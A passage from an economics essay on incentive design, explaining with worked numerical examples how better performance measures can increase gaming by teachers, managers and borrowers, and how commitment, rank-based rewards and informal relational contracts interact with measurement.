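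That suggests a more believable route to harm than a principal who is always naive. With k = 2 and h = 0.4 again, suppose that years of scandals have taught a district to keep b at 0.27, the best level for its old test. It then buys a test with an alignment of 0.9, believes the publisher's assurance that nobody can coach for it, and sets b at 0.9. Manipulation rises from 0.13 to 0.45, and surplus falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Because surplus stays positive, someone who compared the scheme only with a fixed salary would not notice the loss. However, the district loses only if it overshoots by a lot. The best b for the new test is 0.47, and the district does better than before as long as b stays below about 0.85.

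Some principals may not want to learn. *The Cynical Explanation of Dysfunction*, a chapter in *Measuring and Managing Performance*, discusses designers who seem to persist with control by measurement even though they know it is unlikely to work. The chapter argues that after enough rounds of measurement and dysfunction, it becomes hard to believe that they are making honest mistakes. An official whose career depends on rising scores may not want to find out how teachers produced them. But such an official is maximising something other than S, so the remedy would be to change the official's own incentives.

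It seems quite possible that the principal would lose just after a switch, particularly where manipulation does serious direct harm. She would lose permanently only if she couldn't see the damage or didn't bear it.

### Aligning the agent instead of the measure

When a measure covers a task badly, a district could improve the measure, but it could also hire teachers who care about that task. Two papers from 2026 conclude that a principal who can measure some activities better than others should often want an agent who disagrees with her.

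*Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) and *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) use nearly the same model. A manager divides a fixed resource between two activities, such as profit and social impact. The manager knows more than the firm about how productive each activity currently is, and has a preferred division that they would choose if they weren't paid to do otherwise. The firm has its own preferred division, and each side is worse off when the actual division differs from the one it prefers. The firm can pay separately for measured profit and measured impact. An activity is well measured if its measure rises most when the activity is most productive.

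If profit is better measured, the firm should reward it more strongly, because that encourages the manager to act on what they know. But stronger rewards also shift resources away from impact. The firm can offset this by hiring a manager biased towards impact, which lets it reward profit even more strongly.

Suppose, for example, that the firm wants to devote half its resources to impact, the costs of straying equal 1 for both sides, and productivity and both measures are equally variable. The correlation between true and measured productivity is 0.9 for profit and 0.3 for impact. With a manager who shares the firm's preferences, the papers' formulas give incentives of 0.35 on profit and 0.25 on impact, and the manager puts an average of 40 per cent of resources into impact. The best manager for the firm would privately prefer to put in 65 per cent. With that manager, the incentives become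 0.375 and 0.225, and the average share rises to the 50 per cent the firm wants.

The gain from using a biased manager is small. Incentives add 0.195 to surplus with the like-minded manager, and the biased manager adds another 0.0075, about 4 per cent as much. A firm with a satisfactory manager would hardly find that worth the cost of a replacement. The gain grows with the square of the difference between the two correlations, so it would be larger where one activity is almost unmeasurable.

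Neither model includes manipulation, meaning actions that create no value, but the incentives derived from the models would affect it. In the example, the two incentives add up to 0.6 with either manager. If both measures were equally easy to manipulate, the biased manager would manipulate profit more and impact less than the other manager, and the total would be the same. If impact scores were easier to inflate, which seems likely because impact is so hard to measure, total manipulation would be lower with the biased manager.

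The measure's alignment depends on which efforts the reward encourages, while the agent's alignment depends on what the agent would do without any reward. A teacher who loves mathematical argument may be a poor match for the district's priorities and still be the right person to hire if the test covers only calculation, because the teacher's taste for argument offsets the bonus's push toward calculation. If the district buys a test that covers reasoning, its reason for preferring that teacher weakens. Chaigneau and colleagues similarly find that firms should want less biased managers as their measures of impact improve.

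There is no case for a biased agent when the firm measures the two activities equally well, even if it measures both badly. Chaigneau and Sahuguet list other situations in which a like-minded agent is best, such as when the agent knows nothing that the principal doesn't, or when the measures are unrelated to output, in which case she should not pay for performance at all.

They also find that better measurement need not raise total welfare across an economy when the supply of managers is fixed. Their formula for surplus shows that this is only a narrow exception to the no-loss argument. Within a single firm, better measurement of an activity reduces surplus only if the best incentive on that activity is negative. That can happen when a manager is so devoted to impact that the firm has to cut their pay as measured impact rises. Such a manager holds back most when impact looks most productive,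 and a more accurate measure makes it more likely that impact really is most productive at those times. The same is true in the simple model, where the effect of alignment on surplus at a fixed b is b itself, so a better measure helps only if b is positive.

Real firms are harder to interpret than either model because managers and firms choose each other. Firms that measure impact badly tend to attract the managers who care about it most, and in the models, poor measurement of one activity makes weaker incentives optimal for both. So managers with a strong bias towards impact may have weaker profit incentives than other managers, even though any single firm would give them stronger ones than it would give others.

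As evidence, Chaigneau and colleagues cite one study finding that hospitals run by physicians tend to have higher quality, and another finding that the pay of non-profit hospital chiefs increasingly follows profits and size instead of quality. Both findings fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation: boards reward what they can count, and doctors happen to run good hospitals. A sharper prediction is that the gap between financial and quality incentives should be wider for physician chiefs than for other chiefs.

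## When the weight on a measure follows the trust placed in it

A principal can protect herself from a better measure by leaving the incentive strength, b, at its old level, but in many settings nobody chooses b. Employers read an applicant's exam results and offer what they think the applicant is worth. Lenders set interest rates by credit score, and investors value a company by its reported earnings. In these settings, the incentive strength is the weight these readers put on the score when they estimate the quality it is meant to measure, and they give it more weight when they trust it more. No single reader can keep that weight low. For example, an employer who discounted strong results more than her rivals did would lose the best applicants to them.

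### Pay that follows inferred quality

A minimal version shows how this can increase manipulation. Employers want to know an applicant's quality, q, but they see only

score = q + λ(t + m).

The trait t, which could be skill at taking exams, raises the score but is worth nothing to employers, and m is manipulation. The exposure λ is how strongly the trait and manipulation affect the score, and purifying the score means lowering λ. Quality and the trait are independent, each with a variance of 1, and everyone has the same manipulation cost, k.

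All applicants face the same incentive, so they all manipulate by the same amount, which employers can work out and subtract. Applicants manipulate anyway, because employers would subtract that amount from an honest applicant's score too. Employers can't subtract the trait, which differs from person to person. The score has a variance of 1 + λ², of which quality contributes 1, so the best estimate of quality rises by b = 1/(1 + λ²) for each additional point. If employers pay what they infer, one unit of manipulation adds λ points to the score and λ/(1 + λ²) to pay.

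Purifying the score from λ = 3 to 2 to 1 raises this return from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5. Purifying it further, to λ = 0.5, lowers the return to 0.4.

Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find the same pattern in markets that allocate scarce opportunities by metrics people can game. Where evaluations set a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, partly removing gameable variation from the metric increases gaming exactly when that variation dominates the metric. Trust in the metric then rises faster than its exposure to gaming falls. In the minimal version, gameable variation dominates when λ is above 1, because the trait then contributes more variance than quality does. A 1 per cent cut in exposure raises the weight on the score by 1.6 per cent from λ = 2, but by only 0.4 per cent from λ = 0.5.

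Luck makes the condition harder to meet. If luck adds another 1 to the variance of the score, purification increases manipulation only when λ is above about 1.4. So a weak correlation between score and quality is not enough to show that purification would increase manipulation in a market. Showing that also requires knowing how much of the remaining variance in the score is gameable and how much is chance, which is usually hard to determine.

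### Who pays for the extra manipulation

In the minimal version, employers are better informed after each purification, even though manipulation grows. Between λ = 3 and λ = 1, the average squared error of their estimates falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Score inflation, λm, also falls, because each unit of manipulation moves the score less. But applicants waste more effort, and with k = 1 the cost of that effort rises from 0.045 to 0.125 per person.

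Competition among employers keeps average pay equal to applicants' average quality, however accurate the score is, so applicants as a group bear all of that increase. An applicant one standard deviation above average in quality gains 0.4 in pay, because employers now recognise more of the difference, and loses 0.08 to additional manipulation. An applicant one standard deviation below average loses 0.4 in pay and the same 0.08 to manipulation.

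A single firm can bear the cost instead if it sets raises by inferred quality and has to attract recruits who foresee the effort they will put into chasing a high score. It then has to compensate them through the starting salary. The purer score leaves the firm worse off if the reduction of 0.4 in squared error is worth less to it than 0.08 per recruit. This might happen in a job where everyone does much the same work and knowing who is best changes little besides pay. If the score also responded to useful effort, though, the rise in b from 0.1 to 0.5 would encourage that effort too, and the firm would be more likely to gain.

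### Places that go by rank

The result changes when the score decides who gets one of a fixed number of places. A university with 1,000 places and only a test to judge applicants by admits the 1,000 highest scorers, whether it thinks the test is excellent or just better than a lottery. The value of another point to an applicant depends on how many rivals it lets them overtake, and therefore on how widely the scores are spread, not on how much the university trusts the test. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + λ²), so the return to manipulation is proportional to λ/√(1 + λ²).

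| Exposure, λ | Weight on the score, b | Return when pay follows inferred quality | Return when places go by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The last column is in arbitrary units, so only its direction matters, and it falls throughout. Purification bunches the scores together, so gaining a point means overtaking more rivals. Between λ = 3 and λ = 1, a point becomes about 2.2 times as valuable, but a unit of manipulation yields only a third as many points. Gans and Kominers prove that, in their model, when evaluations assign positions by rank, purification never backfires and average gaming falls steadily.

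Changing the method of payment is therefore a practical remedy. A school district worried about its new test could give a fixed number of awards to the highest-scoring teachers instead of paying for each point. But the value of the prize must also stay fixed. If employers trust a university's degree more because its entrance test has improved, a place there becomes more valuable, so the reward for a high score again rises with trust in the test. In the table, the prize would have to grow by about a third to cancel the benefit of going from λ = 3 to λ = 1.

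Gans and Kominers also study how reliably each market matches the best candidates with the best opportunities. They find that gaming sometimes improves this sorting, and that an imperfect metric sometimes sorts better than a perfect one. Both results depend on the curvature of the prizes, meaning whether each step up is worth more or less than the step before.

A small example, which is not from the paper, suggests how a perfect metric could sort candidates worse than a gameable one. Suppose the top prizes are far larger than the rest, so people with good prospects manipulate more than people with poor ones. Manipulation then magnifies the real differences between candidates, making them easier to see through the noise. If the score is quality plus luck, each with a variance of 1, its correlation with quality is 0.71. Now add a gameable part with λ = 0.5, and let manipulation rise by one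 unit for each unit of a candidate's expected score before any manipulation. The correlation becomes 0.77. Employers sort better, although candidates waste effort on manipulation that the cleaner score would have prevented. This result depends on luck affecting the score. Without luck, the cleaner score would equal quality, and no other score could sort better.

### When some people game better than others

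When everyone manipulates equally, manipulation wastes effort but misleads nobody. In practice, some applicants manipulate more than others because they have tutors or fewer scruples. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if they had no reason to impress anyone, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond that. A high score can come from either. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

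*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) gives a linear model of this in which gaming ability corresponds to 1/k. A person still manipulates by b/k, but k now differs between people. Suppose gaming ability and the natural action are independent, each with a variance of 1. The score is the natural action plus b times gaming ability, so its variance is 1 + b². The best estimate of the natural action therefore puts a weight of 1/(1 + b²) on the score. That weight is also the incentive to manipulate, so b must equal 1/(1 + b²), which gives b = 0.68. The average squared error of the estimate is then 0.32, compared with 1 for a reader who never sees the score.

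Suppose landlords start to use a credit score that only lenders used before, and borrowers care about both groups equally. Each point is worth twice as much to a borrower as it would be if only lenders used the score. The weight settles at 0.50, and the lenders' error rises from 0.32 to 0.50. Frankel and Kartik call this an externality, in which showing people's actions to additional observers can worsen the information of existing ones.

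A better measure can therefore hurt the principal who already relies on it, even if she makes no mistake. Suppose a credit bureau improves its score so that borrowers' gaming ability varies a fifth less around the same average. If lenders remain the only users, their error falls from 0.32 to 0.26, although manipulation rises by just under 10 per cent because they rely on the score more. If the improvement persuades landlords to adopt the score, manipulation rises by more than 60 per cent and the lenders' error rises to 0.44, which leaves them worse off than they were with the old score. But the landlords' error falls from 1 to 0.44, and the two groups together are better informed than before.

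Manipulation doesn't always destroy information. If people differ only in ability, and the more able ones find it easier to score highly, readers can often infer everyone's ability exactly, as Frankel and Kartik acknowledge. The principal then loses no accuracy, and only the agents are worse off. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) examines the fraction of their private surplus that agents waste this way. With a standard cost function, that fraction depends neither on the stakes nor on the difficulty of the test. A harder test leads people to aim for lower scores, but each score is harder to reach. Lowering the stakes reduces the waste, but it reduces the benefits of looking able in the same proportion.

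### What commitment is worth

In the linear example, a naive designer first sets b at 1, the right weight for data that nobody has manipulated. When she re-estimates the relationship from the data she then receives, she gets 0.5. People manipulate less at that weight, so her next estimate is 0.8, the one after that is 0.61, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this weight a fixed point. A designer who learns from experience can reach it, and it's far better for her than the initial weight of 1.

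She can still do better if she can commit to a weight in advance. She should then choose 0.59, although the data she gets at that weight would justify 0.74. The table divides her error into lost information, which would remain even if she read the score in the best possible way, and misuse, which is the error she adds by reading it in some other way.

| How the designer sets the weight | b | Lost information | Misuse | Total error |
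|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commits in advance | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Keeps re-estimating | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Assumes no manipulation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At 0.68 the designer is making the best use of the data she has, so lowering the weight slightly makes her use of that data almost no worse. It also reduces manipulation straight away, which makes the data more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that in their linear model the best committed weight is always below any positive fixed point. In the naive case, the total error is as large as if she ignored the score, and it would be larger if she also failed to subtract the average amount of manipulation.

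Both the designer and the agents are worse off when the designer can't commit to a weight. Her error is about a tenth higher than it would be with the committed weight. The agents receive the same on average either way, but they would spend about a quarter less on manipulation with the committed weight. The most skilled gamers are the exception, because they benefit from a heavy weight on the score.

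The gain can be far larger than a tenth if the people who game the measure most also have the least to offer. Frankel and Kartik mention sellers who buy fake reviews and may well cut corners on their products too. As a shopping site gives ratings more weight, bad sellers inflate theirs more, and the ratings bunch together. The site then has reason to give each small difference more weight, which encourages more fake reviews. In an extreme case of their model, where the worst sellers are almost exactly the ones most inclined to cheat, the process settles at a weight near 4, where ratings are almost useless. By committing to a weight near 2, the site could rank the sellers almost perfectly.

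The advice to set the weight below the fixed point depends on what the designer wants. It becomes stronger if she also cares about the effort people waste, as a government should when it sets the rules for a benefit. It can reverse if manipulation is partly useful work. A firm that gives employees a trial project may value the project itself, and a school may want pupils to study for the exam, so either might prefer a weight above the fixed point. The advice can also reverse if the designer is looking for gaming ability itself, since skill at preparing for a test may predict success on a degree course. In the linear example with independent traits, she should set the weight above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than 38 per cent of what she wants to match.

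Many principals can't commit. Frankel and Kartik suggest that Google or Amazon may have enough market power to do so, but a college that underused test scores would do worse than its competitors. They infer that admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more. A government rule or an agreement among colleges could help, and a principal who deals with the same people for years may have a reputation to protect. The rule should also be simple enough for outsiders to check. A nonlinear rule would typically be more accurate, as Frankel and Kartik point out in their slides (2020), but a linear one is easier to verify and so to commit to.

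Ball offers another solution in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019). A lender might try to discourage distortion by reacting less to a borrower's record, but the borrower would then distort it less, making it more reliable, and the lender would want to react to it more. An intermediary such as a credit bureau can solve this problem by giving the lender a single score instead of the full record. The bureau can put less weight on the items that borrowers most easily distort, and the lender can't restore that weight because it sees only the score. Ball shows that this coarser information can improve the lender's predictions, though a decision-maker acting alone would always prefer to know more.

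### When less noise stops the learning

In the linear example with independent traits, random noise in the score only hurts the designer. Adding noise with a variance of 1 lowers the fixed point from 0.68 to 0.45 and reduces manipulation by a third, but it raises her error from 0.32 to 0.55. A more precise score therefore helps her even if it leads people to manipulate more.

Precision is less safe when the principal has to make a yes-or-no decision. In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), applicants choose how much effort to put into a noisy signal, and the principal wants to approve only good applicants. When the signal is highly precise, there are two equilibria. In one, she sets a standard and the better applicants exert enough effort to exceed it. In the other, nobody makes any effort and she rejects everyone. Effort is pointless if she rejects every application, and without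 effort the signal gives her no reason to approve any. Both sides lose in this second equilibrium, because good applicants go without approval and the principal forgoes what she would have gained from them. The paper suggests that universities might screen better by giving standardised tests less weight, which would also reduce competition to prepare for them.

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) shows that a more transparent measure can also slow learning over time. An investor funds a startup without knowing whether it is worth funding, though the startup knows. She watches a stream of noisy performance reports. A good startup's reports improve steadily, but a weak one's do so only if it spends money to boost them, for example on promotions that inflate the number of users. From time to time, such as at a board meeting, the investor can withdraw. She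 wants to leave a weak startup and keep a good one, and the reports matter to her only as evidence of which she has.

A sufficiently patient weak startup boosts its performance only a little while its reputation is good, and stops when its reputation is too poor to recover. It boosts most when the investor is about to switch from staying to leaving. So if she has frequent chances to leave, expected performance peaks just before she withdraws. Ekmekci and colleagues think this may explain why companies such as Theranos and Luckin Coffee reported spectacular figures shortly before collapsing. These cases fit the prediction, but famous collapses are not a test of it.

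More transparent reports, meaning those with a higher ratio of signal to noise, have two opposing effects on how fast the investor learns. Each report is more informative for a given amount of boosting, but a weak startup also has more reason to boost, because honest reports would quickly reveal its weakness. When reports become extremely transparent, which effect is larger depends on how often the investor can leave.

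Suppose a weak startup earns 2 a year while it reports honestly and 1 a year while it boosts, and discounts the future at a rate of 0.5 a year. If boosting kept it funded forever, boosting would be worth 1/0.5, or 2. If it revealed that it was weak, it would earn 2 a year until the investor's next chance to leave. With two chances a year on average, that is worth 2/(0.5 + 2), or 0.8, so the startup prefers to boost. With one chance every ten years, it is worth 2/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 3.3, so the startup prefers to report honestly. The two options are worth the same at one chance every two years.

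When chances are more frequent than that, the investor's payoff falls towards what she would get with no reports at all as transparency increases without limit. She still learns something, but never enough to change her decision, because a weak startup boosts so heavily near the point of withdrawal that the investor's opinion almost stops moving there. Her payoff is higher at intermediate levels of transparency, so beyond some point, better reports make her worse off. This happens even though she understands the game perfectly and makes no mistakes, because she can't promise not to act on what she learns.

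A weak startup doesn't necessarily profit from the investor's loss. If reports were pure noise, an investor who began optimistic would never leave, and the startup would collect 2 a year without boosting. If reports are almost noiseless, she still hardly ever leaves, but the startup has to boost nearly all the time and earns only 1 a year. So compared with pure noise, the investor gains nothing and the weak startup bears the cost of boosting. A good startup doesn't have this cost, and it also keeps its funding for a very long time.

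The trouble comes from the investor's freedom to react, so she can benefit from being slow. Suppose she gains 1 by leaving a weak startup and loses 1 by leaving a good one, initially considers the two equally likely, and discounts at 0.5 a year. With extremely transparent reports and two chances a year to leave, her payoff is close to zero. With one chance every ten years, it is close to 0.08, despite the long wait. The delay commits her to not reacting quickly, and Ekmekci and colleagues conclude that she doesn't always have a reason to remove it. Patience on both sides makes the problem worse. As the investor and the startup come to care equally about the distant future, a weak startup boosts almost constantly, and she learns nothing she can use.

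## How a better formal measure can destroy an informal agreement

A principal who can't bind herself by contract may still keep a promise if she would lose a valuable relationship by breaking it. Economists call an agreement kept for this reason a relational contract. Suppose a school district promises a bonus to every teacher whose lessons its inspectors judge to be good. No court could enforce the promise, because a judge can't tell whether the lessons were good. The district pays anyway, because teachers it had cheated once would no longer put in effort for a promised bonus.

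Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, combines formal and informal rewards. About half of a typical worker's pay comes from a fixed rate for each item produced. The other half is a year-end bonus that depends on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. This pay system prompted Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) to study how the two kinds of reward affect each other in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. They found that a better formal measure can make an informal promise impossible to believe. This can leave the principal worse off even if nobody manipulates the measure and she makes no mistake.

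### When a promise is credible

In each period the agent works, and the principal then decides whether to pay the informal bonus, B. If she refuses, she saves B once. From then on the agent ignores her promises, and the best she can do is a contract on the formal measure alone. Let V be the surplus per period while the agreement lasts, F the surplus per period under this fallback, and r the interest rate per period. A gain of 1 in every future period is worth 1/r today, so the promise is credible only if

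B ≤ (V − F)/r.

The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives a more general bound from the economist Jonathan Levin. The gap between the largest and smallest discretionary payments can't exceed the discounted value of what the relationship adds.

The interest rate r also has to account for the risk that the relationship will end for some other reason. Under Baker and colleagues' formula, r is 0.2 if the ordinary interest rate is 5 per cent a year and the relationship has a one in eight chance of ending each year.

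Anything that makes the future of the relationship less valuable weakens the promise. Baker and colleagues interpret events at IBM in the early 1990s this way. As the prospects of its mainframe business worsened, the company abandoned its policy of lifetime employment and began to judge its business units on measured results. By raising F, a better formal measure can also weaken the promise, even if the business is not declining.

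### A worked example

Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal and happens with probability a, which the agent chooses at a cost of a². Both can see whether the agent succeeds, but neither could prove it in court. An agent who expects a bonus of B for success chooses a = B/2, which produces a surplus of B/2 − B²/4. A full bonus of 1 gives the highest possible surplus, 0.25.

A formal measure with alignment c gives a surplus of only c²/4 when the principal uses it alone. As in Budde's formula, the principal gets a share c² of the ideal surplus. The paper takes its misalignment from Baker's earlier model of changing circumstances.

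Let r be 0.2, and suppose the principal pays only the informal bonus and keeps the formal measure as her fallback. The full bonus is credible if 1 ≤ (0.25 − c²/4)/0.2, which holds for alignment c up to about 0.45. If the measure is better aligned than that, she has to promise a smaller bonus. At c = 0.6, the largest credible bonus is 0.6, and surplus is still 0.21.

Once the formal measure's alignment passes 0.6, no informal bonus is credible. A smaller bonus would be less tempting to withhold, but it would also get less work out of the agent, so the principal would have less to lose by withholding it. She has to rely on the formal measure alone, and surplus drops from 0.21 to 0.09. The measure would need an alignment of about 0.92 to make her as well off as she was just before the promise failed.

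The earlier argument that a principal who sets incentives optimally can't lose from better alignment doesn't apply here. It assumed that she could carry on exactly as before, but the old agreement worked only while her alternative to it was poor. Setting the new test aside wouldn't help, because teachers know she could still use it after cheating them.

The principal might do better if she could make the measure unusable. In *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, a retrospective on this work, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022) suggest that the two sides could gain by making a performance measure prohibitively expensive to collect. In the example, the full bonus would be credible without a formal measure, and surplus would be 0.25. But this again requires commitment, because a district that has scrapped a test can usually reinstate it.

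### Paying both bonuses at once

A sensible principal would combine the two kinds of bonus, but the example leaves out such contracts. Baker and colleagues show that she should make the informal bonus as large as she credibly can, up to 1, and use the formal one for what remains. In the units of the earlier model and without manipulation, the best formal bonus is (1 − B)c, where B is the informal bonus.

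Adding a formal bonus makes the agreement more valuable, which makes a larger promise credible. With the numbers above, the paper's formula for the largest credible informal bonus becomes 2 − 0.8/(1 − c²), limited to the range 0 to 1.

| Alignment, c | Informal bonus, B | Formal bonus, b | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
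| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Surplus now falls gradually, so the simple example exaggerates how suddenly it drops. The informal bonus now survives until c is about 0.77, where surplus reaches its lowest point, 0.15. After that, improving the measure helps the principal, but she doesn't get back to 0.25 until the measure is perfect.

In the school example, the calculation test has an alignment of 0.32 and the mixed test has an alignment of 0.89. With the calculation test, the full informal bonus is credible and the district's surplus is 0.25. Switching to the better-aligned mixed test eliminates the informal bonus and reduces the surplus by a fifth, to 0.20.

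How much she can lose depends heavily on r. At its lowest point, surplus falls short of the ideal by a share of 2r, which is 40 per cent when r is 0.2 and 10 per cent when r is 0.05. At 0.05 the full informal bonus is still just credible under the mixed test, so the switch does no harm. A more patient principal is safer here, whereas patience made things worse for the investor who could not stop herself reacting to a startup's reports. Principals are most at risk when their agents change often or their own future is uncertain.

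The model contains no manipulation, so the fall in surplus from 0.25 to 0.16 happens without it. But the collapse of an informal agreement can also increase manipulation, because a formal bonus gives the agent a reason to manipulate the formal measure, while an informal bonus that depends on real success does not. If teachers could cheat on the test, they would have no reason to do so at an alignment of 0.4, where the bonus is informal, but a strong reason at 0.8, where it is formal.

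Informal judgment can also correct a formal measure. At Lincoln Electric, supervisors consider output in the year-end rating, even though the piece rate already rewards it. Baker and colleagues analyse a principal who pays for a measured result and promises to top up the payment when the measure understates the agent's work. A district might do this for teachers whose pupils learn much that the test barely measures.

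The same limit applies to these corrections. The principal is most tempted to withhold the largest ones, so she may be unable to promise them credibly. She then does best to set the formal rate higher than she would if the agent trusted her completely. This reduces the top-ups she has to promise, but she also overpays for results when the measure is easy to raise.

### When a better measure strengthens the promise

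The same paper also shows that improving a formal measure can strengthen an informal agreement if the measure is poor enough. After a broken promise, the two sides will use a formal contract only if it is worth more to them than parting. If the measure is too poor for that, a breach ends the relationship, and the principal's fallback is whatever the two can get separately. Improving the measure then makes the relationship more valuable without changing the fallback, so the principal can credibly promise a larger informal bonus.

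Suppose the two sides could get a total of 0.1 per period by separating, with everything else as before. With an alignment of 0.5, the formal contract alone gives 0.06, so they would rather separate. No informal bonus is credible by itself, because the relationship would produce too little beyond 0.1 for the principal to keep the promise. But combining an informal bonus of 0.6 with a formal bonus of 0.2 works, and gives a surplus of 0.22. The small formal bonus adds enough value to make the informal promise credible, and the informal bonus gives the two sides a reason to stay together.

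If alignment rises to 0.6, the informal bonus rises to 0.65 and surplus to 0.23. The effect reverses at about 0.63, where the formal contract alone becomes worth as much as ending the relationship. By 0.7, the largest credible informal bonus has fallen to 0.43 and surplus to 0.21, leaving the principal slightly worse off than at 0.5.

Which of the two results holds therefore depends on whether the formal measure affects the fallback, F. Gibbons and colleagues write F as the larger of the surplus from the best formal contract and the combined value of the outside options. A better measure weakens the informal promise if the formal contract's surplus is larger, and strengthens it if the outside options are worth more.

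Baker and colleagues see Lincoln Electric as a case in which the piece rate and the year-end bonuses supported each other. The company must have been greatly tempted to hold back some of the bonuses, which took about half of its profits before tax and bonuses. But the piece rate helped make workers more than twice as productive as the industry average, so the company had a lot to lose if they stopped trusting it.

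Their other example is O.M. Scott, a former division of the conglomerate ITT. After a leveraged buyout, its debts gave it clear targets for cash flow and working capital. The company introduced larger and more variable bonuses, and half of a top manager's bonus depended on personal goals that a superior assessed. This fits the theory, but the buyout also brought new owners and heavy financial pressure, and either could have changed how the company paid its managers. Neither case shows what would have happened to the informal bonus if only the formal measure had improved.

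### What happens after a broken promise

These results depend on what people would do after a breach, which can seldom be observed in a relationship that has lasted. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent would never again accept an informal promise but would accept a formal contract as readily as before. They acknowledge that the second assumption may be wrong. Formal schemes often need trust too, for example in an unwritten understanding that the principal won't raise the target as soon as people reach it. If an employer cheated her workers on an informal bonus, they might stop believing in the formal one as well. Their fallback would then be to end the relationship, and a better formal measure would make her informal promises more credible.

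The assumption that a breach destroys trust permanently is also questionable. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023) point out in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* that after a breach the parties face exactly the same situation as at the beginning. If they could agree to cooperate then, it is not obvious why they couldn't do so again. A principal who expected quick forgiveness would have little reason to keep any promise, whatever the formal measure.

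But the agent can punish the principal without ending cooperation. As Fahn and colleagues explain, the two sides could return to an efficient agreement on terms that leave whoever broke the promise with no more than the fallback. The principal would then lose as much as if cooperation had ended, so a better fallback would soften the punishment in the same way.

It also appears in Schmidt and Schnitzer's *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Contracts*, whose model has quite different details. The principal sees everything the agent does, but a court can verify only some of it. If another action becomes verifiable, a formal contract can fix that action, which leaves the agent fewer ways to cheat. But the two sides may also be able to manage with formal contracts after a breach, which makes the threat to end the relationship less believable. If the second effect is larger, the parties can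 no longer agree on some things they could have agreed on before.

Schmidt and Schnitzer show that this can happen even when formal contracts cost nothing to write. When they are expensive, the parties may also have to pay for a formal contract on something that an informal understanding would have covered if no such contract had been available.

In *The interaction between explicit and relational incentives*, Sloof and Sonnemans (2011) tested the idea in the laboratory with repeated trust games, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who could gain by letting them down. Participants played two versions of the game, one with worse payoffs to represent a bad formal contract. They were more likely to cooperate in that version. When they could later choose between the two, they picked the worse one more often if the game had no fixed end, which is when a reputation for keeping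 promises is worth most.

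## What happens when manipulation becomes more costly

A school district can leave its test alone and make cheating harder, for example by sending inspectors into classrooms on test day or writing new questions every year. In the linear model, this raises the manipulation cost, k. Teachers' manipulation is m = b/k, where b is the bonus, so raising k reduces manipulation if the bonus stays fixed. But the district then has less reason to keep the bonus low, and if it raises the bonus enough, teachers may manipulate more than before.

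### Why manipulation can rise before it falls

This can't happen if manipulation does no direct harm (h = 0). The best incentive strength is then ck/(k + 1), which grows more slowly than k, so manipulation, c/(k + 1), falls steadily as k rises. Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2014) reach the same conclusion in *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation*, using a richer model where managers know their own productivity before they sign and the contract need not be linear. In that model, a higher manipulation cost goes with less manipulation, more output and a more valuable firm. The firm cares only about output and pay, so manipulation does it no separate harm.

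With direct harm, manipulation under the best contract is

m* = (ck − h)/(k(k + 1)).

Manipulation is zero until k reaches h/c, because below that point any bonus does more harm than good. It then rises, peaks at k = [h + √(h² + ch)]/c, and falls. The table shows this for c = 0.8 and h = 0.4.

| Manipulation cost, k | Incentive strength, b | Manipulation, m | Share of the score that is manipulation | Surplus |
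|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 63% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 1.37 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 42% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 25% | 0.17 |

Between the top two rows, manipulation becomes two thirds more costly and the bonus quadruples. The principal had kept the bonus small because manipulation did so much damage, and now she raises it. Each increase in k leaves her better off. Even at the old bonus, a higher k would have reduced both the harm and the wasted effort, and she raises the bonus only because that benefits her even more.

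Manipulation always peaks while b is less than half of c, the incentive strength the principal would choose if nobody could manipulate. If her best bonus is already more than half of c, she can expect better security to reduce manipulation, even after she adjusts the bonus. Manipulation rises when incentives are very weak, typically where people have had bad experiences with a measure in the past.

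The total cost of manipulation to the agent can rise even as the amount falls. As k rises from 1 to 3, the amount falls from 0.20 to 0.17, but its cost to the agent, km²/2, doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. Someone who surveyed teachers on the hours they put into beating the test would conclude that the inspectors had made things worse, even though manipulation had fallen.

### What this does to the effect of a better measure

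Improving the measure's alignment causes less additional manipulation when manipulation is more costly. Increasing alignment by 0.1 raises manipulation by 0.05 at k = 1 and by 0.025 at k = 3. The same improvement also adds more to surplus at higher k, because its value depends on incentive strength, which grows with k. Better alignment and better security therefore each raise the value of the other.

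Cancelling the additional manipulation takes a lot of security, though. In the earlier example with k = 2 and h = 0.4, raising alignment from 0.6 to 0.9 increased manipulation from 0.13 to 0.23. The district would have to raise k to about 5.2 to bring manipulation back to 0.13 with the new test, and it might reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the money.

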